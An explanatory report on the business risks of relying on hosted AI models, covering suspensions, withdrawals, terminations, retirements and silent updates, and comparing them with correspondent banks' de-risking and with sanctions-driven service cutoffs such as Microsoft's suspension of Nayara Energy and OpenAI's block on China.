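# Provider cutoffs and silent model changes: risks for organizations that depend on AI

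## How organizations depend on hosted AI models and how supply can change

A hosted AI model runs on another company's computers. An organization using it sends text or images over the internet and receives an answer, but never holds a copy of the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their strongest models only in this form, and businesses use them to write software, answer customers, review contracts and sort insurance claims.

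Hosting saves the customer the cost of specialized hardware but leaves the model under the supplier's control. The supplier can switch the model off, stop serving a country, close a customer's account, retire an old version, or change the model without telling anyone. Banks have made comparable decisions about foreign clients, ending business with whole classes of them at once, a practice called de-risking. The harm from a supplier's decision depends on the kind of change and the organization's place in the supply chain.

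### One request and the contracts behind it

In a hypothetical example, a homeowner whose kitchen has flooded sends her insurer a description and photographs. The insurer has hired a claims-handling firm, and an employee there uses claims software to request a draft assessment. The firm is the deployer, the organization that builds a hosted model into its own work. It buys the software from an application vendor, whose program adds some instructions to the homeowner's material and sends everything to a host. The host is a company, often a cloud platform, that serves models made by others. It runs the model and returns the draft. The provider developed the model and sells access to it.

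A firm with its own programmers can shorten the chain by buying directly from the provider, without a vendor or host. But Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, a report for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimate that enterprises bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, notes that large enterprises also often buy model access through hosts such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI or Microsoft Azure.

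The chain of contracts differs slightly from the path of the request. The homeowner has a policy with her insurer, the insurer has a service contract with the claims firm, and the claims firm has a licence from the vendor. If the vendor uses one of Anthropic's models on Bedrock, it has contracts with both Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The AWS contract is the general customer agreement, which AWS (2026) last updated on June 1. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of its models and binds their users to Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic also requires a one-time usage form before first use, which most other model makers on Bedrock do not, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025).

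The vendor must follow the rules of two companies, and it can break one company's rules while complying with the other's. The two companies also have separate responsibilities. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe Bedrock as a third-party environment that AWS hosts and manages, and an older copy of the Bedrock terms includes the customer's agreement that Anthropic is not responsible for Bedrock.

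The claims firm is normally a party to neither contract, but the terms can still apply to it. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026), which the business software company issues to its customers, make any model supplied through Bedrock subject to AWS's service terms and, where they apply, the model maker's. A clause like this passes restrictions down to the vendor's customers, but it does not by itself oblige Amazon or Anthropic to warn those customers, let alone the homeowner, of anything.

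### The parts that can change

The vendor's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests and replies. Each request names a model and carries a credential that identifies the paying account. The supplier can cut a customer off just by no longer accepting that credential.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Meta's Llama is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights. A claims firm that ran Llama on its own machines would keep the model whatever Meta did next. With a closed model, the weights stay with the provider and its hosts.

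A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a name, such as gpt-5, that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses release notes to trace ten documented releases of the model behind deepseek-chat, an alias that the Chinese provider DeepSeek kept in service for nineteen months. A deployer can avoid such changes by pinning, which means requesting a named snapshot instead of the alias.

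Two more components work alongside the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. The claims vendor's prompt might be "Name the policy clause that applies. Never promise payment." A safety classifier is a separate filter that screens requests or replies and can block them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so a claim describing a gruesome injury could get through OpenAI's API but be blocked on Azure, even when both use the same model.

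Pinning a model version therefore prevents fewer changes than it seems to. Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into three layers: the model itself, the system around it (prompts, classifiers and request routing), and the surface, such as a difference between a provider's chatbot and its API. A pinned snapshot should keep the model itself unchanged, but the provider can still adjust the system around it.

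Programmers who build on code that other people maintain have long been able to choose when to adopt a new version and to test it first. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue in *Test Before You Deploy* that hosted models break this convention, because the provider can update weights, safety policies and serving equipment without changing the address where software sends its requests.

### Five events

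A suspension stops access immediately or at short notice and may be temporary. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in June 2026. In a withdrawal, the supplier stops serving a country or class of customer, regardless of what individual customers have done. A termination ends a single customer's access. Anthropic terminated OpenAI's access in July 2025 under a clause against using its service to build competing products. A retirement permanently shuts down a model or interface on an announced date, and the announcement is called a deprecation. A silent update materially changes a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure tied to a version and date.

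| Event | Warning the deployer can expect | What its software receives |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | None, or very little | Errors |
| Withdrawal from a country or class of customer | Anything from none to months, depending on the policy or law behind it | Errors, for the accounts or places concerned |
| Termination of one customer | Whatever the contract requires, which may be nothing | Errors, for that customer and everyone it supplies |
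| Announced retirement | Usually weeks to months | Normal service until the date, then errors or a newer model's output |
| Silent update | None | Replies that look normal but differ in content |

The distinctions between these rows are less clear in practice, partly because providers send notice to whoever holds the account. If the vendor holds it, the claims firm learns of a retirement only when the vendor passes the notice on, which may take time. If the provider terminates the vendor's account, the firm loses its model even if it has broken no rule itself.

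A model's retirement date also depends on whether a deployer uses it through the provider's own API or through a cloud host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, while AWS listed it on Bedrock until September 10, 143 days later. For Cohere's command-r-03-2024, the gap between the provider's API and Bedrock was about eleven months. A deployer that checks only the provider's calendar may rush unnecessarily, but there is no guarantee that the host will always retire a model later.

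When a model is retired, requests to it sometimes go to another model instead of returning an error. Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq, a host, automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. If this happened to the claims software, it would keep running, but on a model that nobody at the firm had tested. A vendor can produce the same effect with failover, which automatically switches to a backup model when the first one fails. Failover keeps the service running, but customers may not notice that the model has changed unless the vendor tells them.

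### How concentrated the buying is

Any of these events affects more organizations when few companies supply the models. The most recent estimate of provider shares, in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), is that Anthropic receives 55% of what enterprises spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% and all other providers 5%. Menlo, which invests in Anthropic, combined survey results with modelled estimates (Campus Technology, *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth*, 2026). The polling firm Morning Consult conducted the survey for Menlo, questioning nearly 400 US decision-makers between September 8 and 26 (岳, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, 2026).

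An older set of shares, 40%, 27% and 21%, often appears without its source, which is Menlo's 2025 edition, based on a survey of 495 US decision-makers that November. Tully and colleagues asked what share of each company's AI workloads ran on which model, weighted the answers by the company's scale, and compared the result with published financial figures where they could. The percentages are therefore estimates of spending inferred from reported usage, not totals from invoices.

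Less than two months after that edition appeared, a rival survey reversed the ranking of the providers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) found that OpenAI received about 56% of model spending at 100 very large companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, so each investor's survey put a company it had backed in first place. The difference need not be due to bias. Menlo counted startups, while Wang and colleagues left them out, and startups buy heavily in coding, where Anthropic is strongest. Still, neither ranking is reliable enough to use alone.

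Two sets of figures come from firms outside venture capital. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payments by customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company. Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the sample at more than 85,000 US businesses. The sample misses large enterprises that manage their spending elsewhere. Enterprise Technology Research, a survey firm, asked roughly 500 respondents which models their companies use and plan to keep. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports the results.

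| Source and period | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Who produced the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Share of enterprise API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% | Investor in Anthropic |
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Share of enterprise API spending | 40% | 27% | 21% | Investor in Anthropic |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Share of model spending, 100 large companies | no figure | about 56% | no figure | Investor in OpenAI |
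| Kharazian, October 2026 | Share of businesses that paid the provider | 44.8% | 40.6% | no figure | Corporate-card company |
| SaaStr, March 2026 | Share of enterprises using the model and planning to continue | 48% | 56% | 40% | Survey firm |

Percentages in the last two rows can total more than 100%, unlike those in the other rows, because one company can pay several providers. The sources differ on which provider leads, but in all of them two or three providers hold a very large share of the market.

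Spending figures also overstate the concentration somewhat. Open-weight models handled 19% of US enterprises' usage in Menlo Ventures' latest figures but accounted for only 4% of spending, because they cost far less. And by Kharazian's count, 1% of businesses bring in 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

None of this shows how much any one deployer depends on a single provider. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% of companies had three or more model families in testing or production, but this does not necessarily mean they could switch if they lost access to one. The legal department may use one model, the programmers another and the call centre a third, with no department able to do its work on another department's model.

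### Four measures and the claims firm

Events as different as a suspension and a silent update can be compared on four measures. The first is the share of work affected, measured in finished work rather than software tools. If a model performs one essential step in processing a claim, the whole claim depends on it. The second is the length of notice, counted from the day the deployer hears of the change. The third is the time needed to switch, which covers choosing a replacement, adapting the instructions, testing, and getting any approvals the deployer's clients require. The fourth is whether the failure is visible, meaning that someone at the deployer would learn of it without checking.

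Switching takes time even between models from the same provider. In a small trial, Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts through seven Claude models and checked the results partly by hand. One model wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Either error would stop a program that expects an exact format.

Suppose the claims firm handles 1,000 claims per working day, 800 of them using one model. If switching models takes 30 working days and staff cannot process the extra claims by hand, the backlog grows by 800 claims for each working day the switch continues after the notice period ends.

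A suspension without notice creates a backlog of 24,000 claims if it lasts until the firm has switched to another model, or 4,000 if it ends after five days. On the first morning, the firm has to decide whether to start switching without knowing how long the suspension will last. If the provider terminates the vendor's account without notice, the backlog is also 24,000, and the vendor's other clients need its engineers in the same week. If the provider withdraws from the firm's country with ten working days' notice, the backlog is 16,000, provided that the replacement's supplier is willing to serve that country.

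A retirement with 60 working days' notice creates no backlog, only 30 days of work that the firm had not budgeted for. But if the vendor withholds the announcement for 50 of those days, the backlog is again 16,000.

A silent update creates no backlog, so any estimate of the damage has to start from how long the change goes unnoticed. Suppose the altered model misreads the excess, the part of the loss that the homeowner pays, in 2% of claims, and the firm audits a sample every 20 working days. If the change comes just after an audit, the firm will process 16,000 claims before the next audit, about 320 of them with the wrong excess. Some of the affected homeowners will already have received their letters by then.

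## Banks that closed foreign accounts: what the evidence shows

A correspondent bank makes cross-border payments on behalf of a bank in another country, called the respondent. Suppose a shop in Chicago buys tables from a furniture maker in Croatia and pays in dollars. The shop's bank and the furniture maker's bank have no accounts with each other, so the payment goes through a large bank in New York where the Croatian bank, the respondent, keeps a dollar deposit. The New York bank adds the money to that deposit, and the Croatian bank credits the furniture maker.

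Correspondents also provide letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the exporter once it has proof of shipment. Few banks do this on a large scale. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that five banks hold 92% of US trade finance claims.

The furniture maker has no contract with the New York bank and may never learn its name. If the New York bank closes the Croatian bank's account, the furniture maker loses its access to dollars even though it did nothing wrong. A claims firm that buys its software from a vendor has much the same relationship with the company that developed the model the software uses.

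During the 2010s, large banks closed many foreign accounts, and critics accused them of de-risking, or dropping whole groups of clients instead of judging each one separately. One bank in California closed the accounts of all its Somali-American money transfer clients, according to *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking*, an article in the trade publication TXF.

### The decision to keep or drop a client

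A correspondent bank handles payments for people it has never met, and the authorities can punish it if some of them turn out to be criminals or under sanctions. So it has to check its clients and the payments they send. Smets (2025) explains in *Cross-border payments* that other banks along the route repeat many of these checks. Smets is an official at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own.

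A simple rule captures the bank's decision. It keeps a client if

margin > screening cost + (probability of a violation × penalty)

where the margin is the yearly income from the client after ordinary costs.

In an example with invented figures, a bank earns a margin of $50,000 on a client and would pay a $100 million penalty if the client involved it in a violation. Without screening, the chance of that is 0.1%, so the expected penalty is $100,000 and the bank should expect to lose $50,000. Screening costs $20,000 and cuts the chance to 0.01%, which lowers the expected penalty to $10,000. The bank now expects to earn $20,000, so it keeps the client.

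A second client has never broken a rule and never will, but the bank earns a margin of only $15,000 on it. Screening and the remaining expected penalty together cost $30,000, so the bank drops the client. It would do so even if screening removed all risk, because screening alone costs more than the margin.

The size of the penalty affects even clients that nobody suspects. If the penalty were $10 million, the expected penalty without screening would be $10,000 per client. The bank would screen neither client and would expect to earn $40,000 from the larger one and $5,000 from the smaller. A tenfold increase in the penalty makes screening worthwhile, but the cost of screening makes the smaller client unprofitable, so the bank drops it.

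Some costs arise once per country instead of once per client. Suppose a bank has 20 clients in one country and expects to earn $20,000 a year from each after screening costs, or $400,000 in all. If it also needs a team that understands the country's laws and companies, and that team costs $600,000 a year, the bank loses $200,000 a year by staying. It will leave the country, even though each client would pass the rule on its own.

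Banks seldom know these probabilities so exactly. *Correspondent Banking Networks* (2019) notes that sanctions laws may forbid a bank from holding an account for a foreign bank that itself has an account with a prohibited bank. The bank's risk then depends partly on its client's other relationships, which the bank cannot easily see.

The penalties that banks risked grew sharply in June 2014, when US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. BNP Paribas had set aside $1.1 billion, and the previous record was the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in 2012 over money laundering. The US Department of Justice also made clear in 2014 that American courts could try any transaction in the world that threatened the integrity of the US financial system. According to Borchert and colleagues, banks came to expect larger penalties and spent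 more on screening.

### How many relationships ended

*On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) measured the decline with data from SWIFT, the network that carries most payment messages between banks. It counted a bank as an active correspondent on each route between two countries where the bank had sent or received at least one message. A bank active on five routes counts five times, so the total is closer to a count of relationships than of banks. The total fell by 20% from 2011 to 2018, with regional declines between 12% in Northern America and 30% in Latin America.

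The latest official figures are for 2022 and come from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a committee of payment authorities that the BIS hosts. Its counts for 22 sub-regions add up to roughly 125,000 relationships worldwide, about one third fewer than in 2011. CPMI had committed to annual reviews only until 2023, and the series ended with the 2022 data. In October 2025, Smets still used a graph that ended in 2022.

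| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–2022 | Change in number of countries reached directly | Countries reached directly by the average country, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | −19.4% | −7.3% | 81.8 |
| Asia | −29.9% | −9.3% | 42.9 |
| Eastern Europe | −34.0% | −12.9% | 63.3 |
| Africa | −34.2% | −14.9% | 24.1 |
| Rest of Europe | −34.2% | −18.4% | 83.4 |
| Oceania | −37.8% | −37.7% | 21.2 |
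| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47.1% | −24.0% | 12.7 |

In most regions the number of countries reached fell much less than the number of correspondents. A country with three banks connecting it to Germany can lose one and still send payments there. Oceania is the exception, because its small island states had few correspondents to begin with. By 2022 all of Micronesia had 23 correspondent relationships left.

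Cross-border payments did not always fall when countries lost correspondent banks. Armenia lost 21% of its correspondents between 2011 and 2022 while the value of its cross-border payments more than quadrupled, and Bangladesh lost 30% while its payments roughly quadrupled. In Afghanistan, which lost 66%, the value of payments fell by 84%. The number of correspondents lost is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of how much harm a country suffered.

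Rice and von Peter point out that part of the apparent growth in payments may come from longer chains of banks, in which one transfer generates several messages. Longer chains also tend to cost more. In a survey by Borchert and colleagues, banks that had kept their access to correspondent services reported that prices rose by 35% on average between 2017 and 2019.

### What happened to exporters

The most detailed evidence on customers of the banks that lost accounts comes from a study by Lea Borchert, Ralph De Haas, Karolin Kirschenmann and Alison Schultz. The newest version, *Broken Relationships*, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, concludes that exports fell significantly at firms whose banks lost correspondents, above all at small and medium-sized firms, and that some firms closed.

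The economists studied Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. They used two surveys to learn when 23 banks in these countries had lost correspondents, and matched the answers to company accounts and bank branch addresses. They then compared each affected exporter with a similar one that had not yet been affected. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares how the two firms changed rather than how large they were. It works only if both firms would have changed in the same way had no bank lost a correspondent.

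The 2023 version counts an exporter as affected if any bank with a branch in its village, town or city had lost a correspondent bank. After matching, it covers 23,751 firms in 706 places. The revised analysis instead links each exporter to its own main bank. Borchert and De Haas reported the revised results in a newspaper column, *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024).

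| Outcome, compared with similar unaffected exporters | 2023 version, by town | 2024 revision, by main bank |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exporting, soon after the loss | 3.8 percentage points lower | 5.2 percentage points lower |
| Probability of exporting, after four years | 35.2 percentage points lower | 19.8 percentage points lower |
| Export revenue | 53% lower after two years | 57% lower after four years |
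| Employment | 3.3% lower within a year, 11.8% after four | Layoffs at many firms, no figure |
| Firm closures | No figure | Some firms closed, no figure |

The long-run estimates deserve less confidence than the immediate ones. At first, a bank's own clients suffered more than the average exporter in town, as one would expect, but after four years the estimates show the reverse. One possible reason is that main-bank records mostly cover larger firms, which may cope better. The four-year estimates also rest on fewer comparisons. In the 2023 version, which tried the same approach, the number of affected firms fell from 5,441 at the start to 1,422 after four years.

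The study covers thousands of firms, but its result depends on few banks. All the lost relationships belong to the 23 surveyed banks, and one bank's loss can affect every town where it has a branch. If one of those banks had other problems at the same time, its clients' troubles could be mistaken for the effect of losing a correspondent. The economists controlled for local lending and the financial strength of local banks, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

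Exporters sold more at home, but mostly after the first two years, and the extra sales did not make up for the lost exports, so total revenue fell. In the 2023 version, exports fell even when the average included clients of unaffected banks in the same town, which indicates that small firms, at least, could not simply switch to a bank that still had correspondents. In the revision, small and young firms had the greatest difficulty, and losses were larger where a firm's bank had few correspondents to begin with.

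Firms elsewhere in the country gained less than one might expect. In the 2023 version, exporters in unaffected towns became slightly less likely to export when more of their industry was hit. The economists suggest that some foreign buyers moved all their orders to another country when part of an industry could no longer deliver.

A separate analysis uses the June 2014 fine as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some places more than others. It compares trade in 17 countries in emerging Europe in the 12 months before the fine with the 12 months after. Countries in the high-withdrawal group lost an average of 19% of their correspondents between 2011 and 2016, while the others lost 7%. Export growth fell by 8 percentage points more in the high-withdrawal group than in the other countries, and import growth fell by 24 percentage points more. Before the fine, export growth in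 the high-withdrawal group had averaged 15%.

The import result is surprisingly large for countries whose loss of correspondents differed by only 12 percentage points. The economists allowed for the dollar's rise in 2014 and found similar results when they excluded trade with Russia and Ukraine, but something else may have affected these countries that year. They describe this analysis as less clean than the one based on firms. The measure of withdrawal also covers five years, so it includes correspondents that left well before or well after the fine.

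### Sanctions as a separate pressure

Money-laundering rules allow a bank to serve a risky client as long as it checks the client and monitors the payments. Sanctions, however, forbid dealings with particular people, companies or countries, even if the bank carries out careful checks.

Over-compliance means refusing business that the law permits to avoid any risk of breaking it. If sanctions exempt food and a bank still refuses to handle a payment for grain, the bank is over-complying. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024), a study of online restrictions, draws on earlier work to explain that exemptions governments write to protect ordinary people often fail because the companies applying the sanctions go further than the law requires. Companies also regularly keep their restrictions after a government has lifted the sanctions.

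The keep-or-drop rule plausibly explains both habits. A permitted payment earns the bank a small fee, but a mistake about whether it is permitted can bring a very large fine. A bank that has left a country would have to pay for new checks to return, and it loses no further business by staying away.

Over-compliance is hard to see in counts of correspondent banks because the counts do not separate forbidden business from permitted business. Rice and von Peter expected countries to lose more correspondents the longer they had been under US sanctions, but found no such effect. Congo and South Sudan gained correspondents. Syria, Yemen and North Korea lost them, but their economies were also shrinking and they were on an international list of places at high risk of money laundering.

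In 2023, banks in Eastern Europe and Central Asia feared that the sanctions on Russia were speeding up de-risking, according to GTR's *EBRD takes on de-risking as Russian sanctions bite*. CPMI's latest available figures, for 2022, do not yet show this in Central Asia, where the number of active correspondents abroad rose by 14% that year. In Eastern Europe the number fell by 2.8%, half as fast as in 2020.

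BNP Paribas was fined in June 2014 for violating sanctions, but banks widely took the fine as a warning about money-laundering enforcement too. The natural experiment based on the fine therefore cannot show which pressure led banks to close foreign accounts.

### The dispute over causes

In *Heat versus Light*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Nance, Tsingou and Kay (2021) accept one part of the usual account of de-risking, that banks cut off clients. They find significant reason to doubt the other two parts, that money-laundering rules made banks do this and that the damage was severe. They examined payment data, media coverage and interviews, and observed the debate at first hand.

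Banks appear to have closed foreign accounts for several reasons at once, including competition from financial technology companies and new rules on how much capital banks must hold. Capital rules make an account less attractive even if the bank has no suspicions about the client. If these rules were the main cause, relaxing anti-money-laundering rules would bring few correspondent banks back.

The fines also only partly fit the usual account. The International Monetary Fund calculated in 2016 that violations of rules on money laundering and terrorist financing accounted for only 16% of the fines banks had paid for misconduct. The best-known US cases involved repeated and systematic violations rather than paperwork errors. A bank with reasonable controls may have had less to fear than bankers claimed.

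Survey results conflict on why banks closed foreign accounts, and they depend partly on which banks responded. In a World Bank survey in 2014 and 2015, 95% of large international banks named money laundering and terrorist financing as a concern behind the closures, but only 19% of local and regional banks did. The large banks made the decision and should know their reasons, but they also stood to gain from looser rules.

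In 2019, Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 local banks in 28 economies about the decline in correspondent banking. Of these banks, 37% said the main reason was that it brought in too little business to justify the cost of additional checks, and 32% cited stricter enforcement of rules on money laundering and terrorist financing. Only 3% blamed lower demand from their own customers.

These answers show why "profitability or compliance" is a poor question. The client with the $15,000 margin is unprofitable only because checking it costs $20,000, so a bank could truthfully give either reason for closing the account. A 2017 survey that Rice and von Peter cite has the same ambiguity. About a third of banks said they had ended relationships that were no longer profitable because of required checks "or other economic reasons".

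CPMI's figures show the number of active correspondents falling in every region in 2012, two years before the BNP Paribas fine, so the fine cannot have started the decline. But the regional falls grew from between 0.4% and 4.1% that year to between 2.9% and 6.7% by 2017. Stricter enforcement may well explain the faster decline, though the timing does not prove it.

The pattern across countries is harder for the sceptics to explain. Rice and von Peter found that countries repeatedly listed for weak controls on money laundering lost some 20 to 25 percentage points more of their correspondent banks than other countries did. If banks had only been saving capital or retreating to their largest markets, one would expect the size of a country's economy to matter more than its controls, but size mattered little. Economic growth and corruption did matter. Rice and von Peter describe their analysis,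 which is a simple comparison, as preliminary.

Compliance costs seem to have been one substantial cause among several. They help explain which countries banks left, and perhaps why the withdrawals sped up after 2014, but not why the withdrawals began.

The disagreement about the damage is partly about scale. Rice and von Peter cite a World Bank study of eight emerging economies, which found limited effects on the economy as a whole because local banks managed with fewer, though more expensive, correspondent relationships. The cost of sending $200 abroad has also declined over time, to 6.5% in early 2025 according to World Bank figures that Smets quotes. A national economy can absorb the loss of some correspondent banks even if an exporter with one bank and one foreign customer goes out of business. The effect on that exporter is the same whether its bank lost the correspondent over capital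 rules or money laundering.

### Were whole regions cut off?

No region in CPMI's figures lost all or nearly all of its correspondents. Rice and von Peter found that a complete loss of access was rare even for single countries, since most remained reachable through longer chains of banks. The small Pacific and Caribbean states came closest to losing access. Between 2011 and 2022, Melanesia lost 63% of its active correspondents abroad and the Caribbean lost 52%. Middle Africa lost 21%, little more than Northern America, which suggests that banks did not withdraw from poor regions across the board.

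Losses of correspondent banks varied between countries in the same region and between banks in the same country. From 2011 to 2016, the number of correspondents was stable in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia but fell by 56% in Moldova, according to Borchert, de Haas and colleagues in *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe*. The comparison of exporters depends on the variation within countries, because it is between firms whose local banks had lost correspondents and similar firms in the same country whose banks had not.

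"Whole regions cut off" is therefore an inaccurate description of the overall result, though it can still describe a single bank's decision. The California bank closed the accounts of an entire group. Banks elsewhere were more selective, but that helped a client in the group only if one of those banks would accept it.

### When other suppliers might do the same

The keep-or-drop rule should apply beyond banking, to any supplier that meets three conditions. First, the authorities can punish it for what its customers do, and the penalty is large compared with the income from a typical customer. Second, checking a small customer costs nearly as much as checking a large one. Third, the supplier can refuse business at little cost to itself. A correspondent bank loses a margin when it closes an account, but, leaving aside any legal remedy the account holder may have, it does not pay for the exporter's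 lost sales.

How much the customer suffers depends on what other suppliers do. If they face the same penalty, they are likely to cut the customer off at about the same time, leaving it with fewer alternatives.

AI providers meet some of these conditions. Sanctions can make them liable for whom they serve, and a few large customers bring in so much of their revenue that many of the others bring in very little. A check that costs the provider a few thousand dollars would be trivial for one of its largest customers but could exceed its whole margin on a small one. If software can do the check for a few cents, the provider has much less reason to drop small customers as a class.

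Unlike a bank in Croatia that relies on access to the dollar system, an AI customer can keep a copy of the software, at least if the model is open-weight. The copy may be weaker than the model it replaces, though, and the customer needs the hardware and staff to run it.

However, replacing a software supplier can be harder than replacing a bank. A different bank can still deliver the money, even if the transfer takes longer and costs more, but a replacement AI model may answer differently, so the customer has to test it first.

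## Sanctions and country limits applied by technology providers

In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union put the company on a sanctions list. Employees lost access to their work email and to company data they needed for daily operations. The case did not involve an AI model, but an organization that pays for a hosted model from a foreign provider is in the same position, because the provider can switch the service off.

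Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, and Kesani Enterprises each hold 49.13% of Nayara. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports that Kesani belongs to the Russian investment group United Capital Partners and a subsidiary of Italy's Mareterra.

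### What EU law required of Microsoft

The EU announced the listing on July 18, and it took effect the next day. Sanctions sometimes include a wind-down period, in which suppliers may finish existing business, but this listing had none, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU-nough Russian oil* (2025). The Council of the European Union's stated reason for the listing was that Nayara works in a sector that provides substantial revenue to the Russian government (*Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) No 269/2014*, 2025).

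The underlying law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (2014), freezes a listed company's assets and forbids anyone bound by the regulation to make "funds or economic resources" available to that company, directly or indirectly. Economic resources are assets of any kind, tangible or intangible, that are not money but can be used to obtain money, goods or services.

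Email does not obviously count as an economic resource. In *Asset freeze and prohibition to make funds and economic resources available* (2023), the European Commission answers a similar question about supplying electricity and water to a yacht in port. It says that a service counts if it enables the listed person to obtain funds, goods or services, and that the supplier must judge this itself. A refiner presumably arranges sales and deliveries by email, so a cautious lawyer could easily conclude that Microsoft's services counted.

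The regulation may not have applied to Microsoft. The version that the Council of the European Union adopted in 2014 covers EU territory, EU citizens anywhere, companies incorporated in a member state, and any other company for business done at least partly in the EU. Microsoft is American and its customer was Indian, but the regulation could still have applied if, for example, a European subsidiary or data centre helped provide the service. Microsoft's short public statement did not address this.

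The regulation also makes it safer for a supplier to refuse a customer by mistake than to serve one by mistake. Member states must set dissuasive penalties for violations, but a supplier that withholds resources in good faith is not liable unless someone proves negligence. A listed company cannot collect compensation for a contract that the sanctions disrupted. These protections lower the cost of refusing a customer in the keep-or-drop rule that describes the banks' decisions. They may protect suppliers less in India, where a court need not apply EU law.

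National authorities in the EU can authorize some exceptions, such as for a sanctioned company's basic needs. But without a wind-down period, a supplier that keeps the service running while it waits for a decision risks violating the sanctions.

### The dispute in Delhi

Nayara said Microsoft suspended its services without discussion or warning, according to Business Standard. Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs* places the loss of Outlook and Teams in the week before the July 30 hearing, while The Week's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* (2025) places it in the week of the hearing. Either way, the suspension came no more than ten days after the listing.

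Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to resume service. It argued that the sanctions came only from the EU and that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to act on them. It also said it had paid for its licences in full, and that its contract, the Microsoft Business and Service Agreement, did not allow Microsoft to suspend service unilaterally.

The argument that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to stop could not have won the case alone, because whether Microsoft had to continue depended mainly on the contract.

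The Delhi High Court never ruled on the merits of *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025). On July 28, the judge heard Nayara's lawyers, with nobody present for Microsoft, and called Microsoft to a hearing two days later, but did not order it to restore service in the meantime. At the second hearing, Nayara's lawyers reported that service was back and asked to continue with the main case. The court instead closed the case, left every argument open and allowed Nayara to file again. On August 6, it added that Nayara could send its grievances to Microsoft, which would have to address them.

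The court's orders contain no ruling in Nayara's favour, although Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour and WorldECR made a similar claim in its headline, *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). The case is therefore not a precedent for a customer that wants a court to keep its service running.

Microsoft's reason for restoring the service is also unclear. The company said it was in "ongoing discussions with the European Union towards service continuity", according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The timing suggests the lawsuit influenced the decision, but Microsoft may also have received an assurance from European officials that week.

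The suspension may have been over-compliance, since Microsoft quickly restored the service while the sanctions remained in force. But Microsoft might instead have obtained an authorization, or rearranged the service so that no part of it ran through the EU. In either case, the suspension could have been legally necessary.

The software outage was only one of Nayara's problems. Shipowners wanted to end their contracts, and the refinery cut production because it was running out of fuel storage. By late September its operations and sales were recovering with government support, according to Bloomberg's *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back* (2025). Nobody has published an estimate of what the loss of email and data alone cost.

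### OpenAI's block on unsupported countries

OpenAI lists the countries where it offers its services. Mainland China and Hong Kong are not on the list, but developers there used the API through proxies, which are servers elsewhere that relay requests. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* cites a report by China's Securities Times that OpenAI had enforced its limits only lightly.

In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would begin blocking them on July 9. A spokeswoman said the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from regions it did not support, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Reports of the warning appeared on June 25, which left developers about two weeks to prepare.

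US sanctions differed among the blocked countries. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs broad sanctions programmes for several of them, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and notes that some of these block people and organizations it has not individually named. The United States had no comparable programme for China as a whole. In its statement, OpenAI cited no law requiring it to refuse every developer there, so the block on China looks like the company's own policy.

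The statement also gave no reason for enforcing the policy at that moment. National security and keeping the models away from Chinese competitors are both plausible motives, but the public record does not show how much either mattered.

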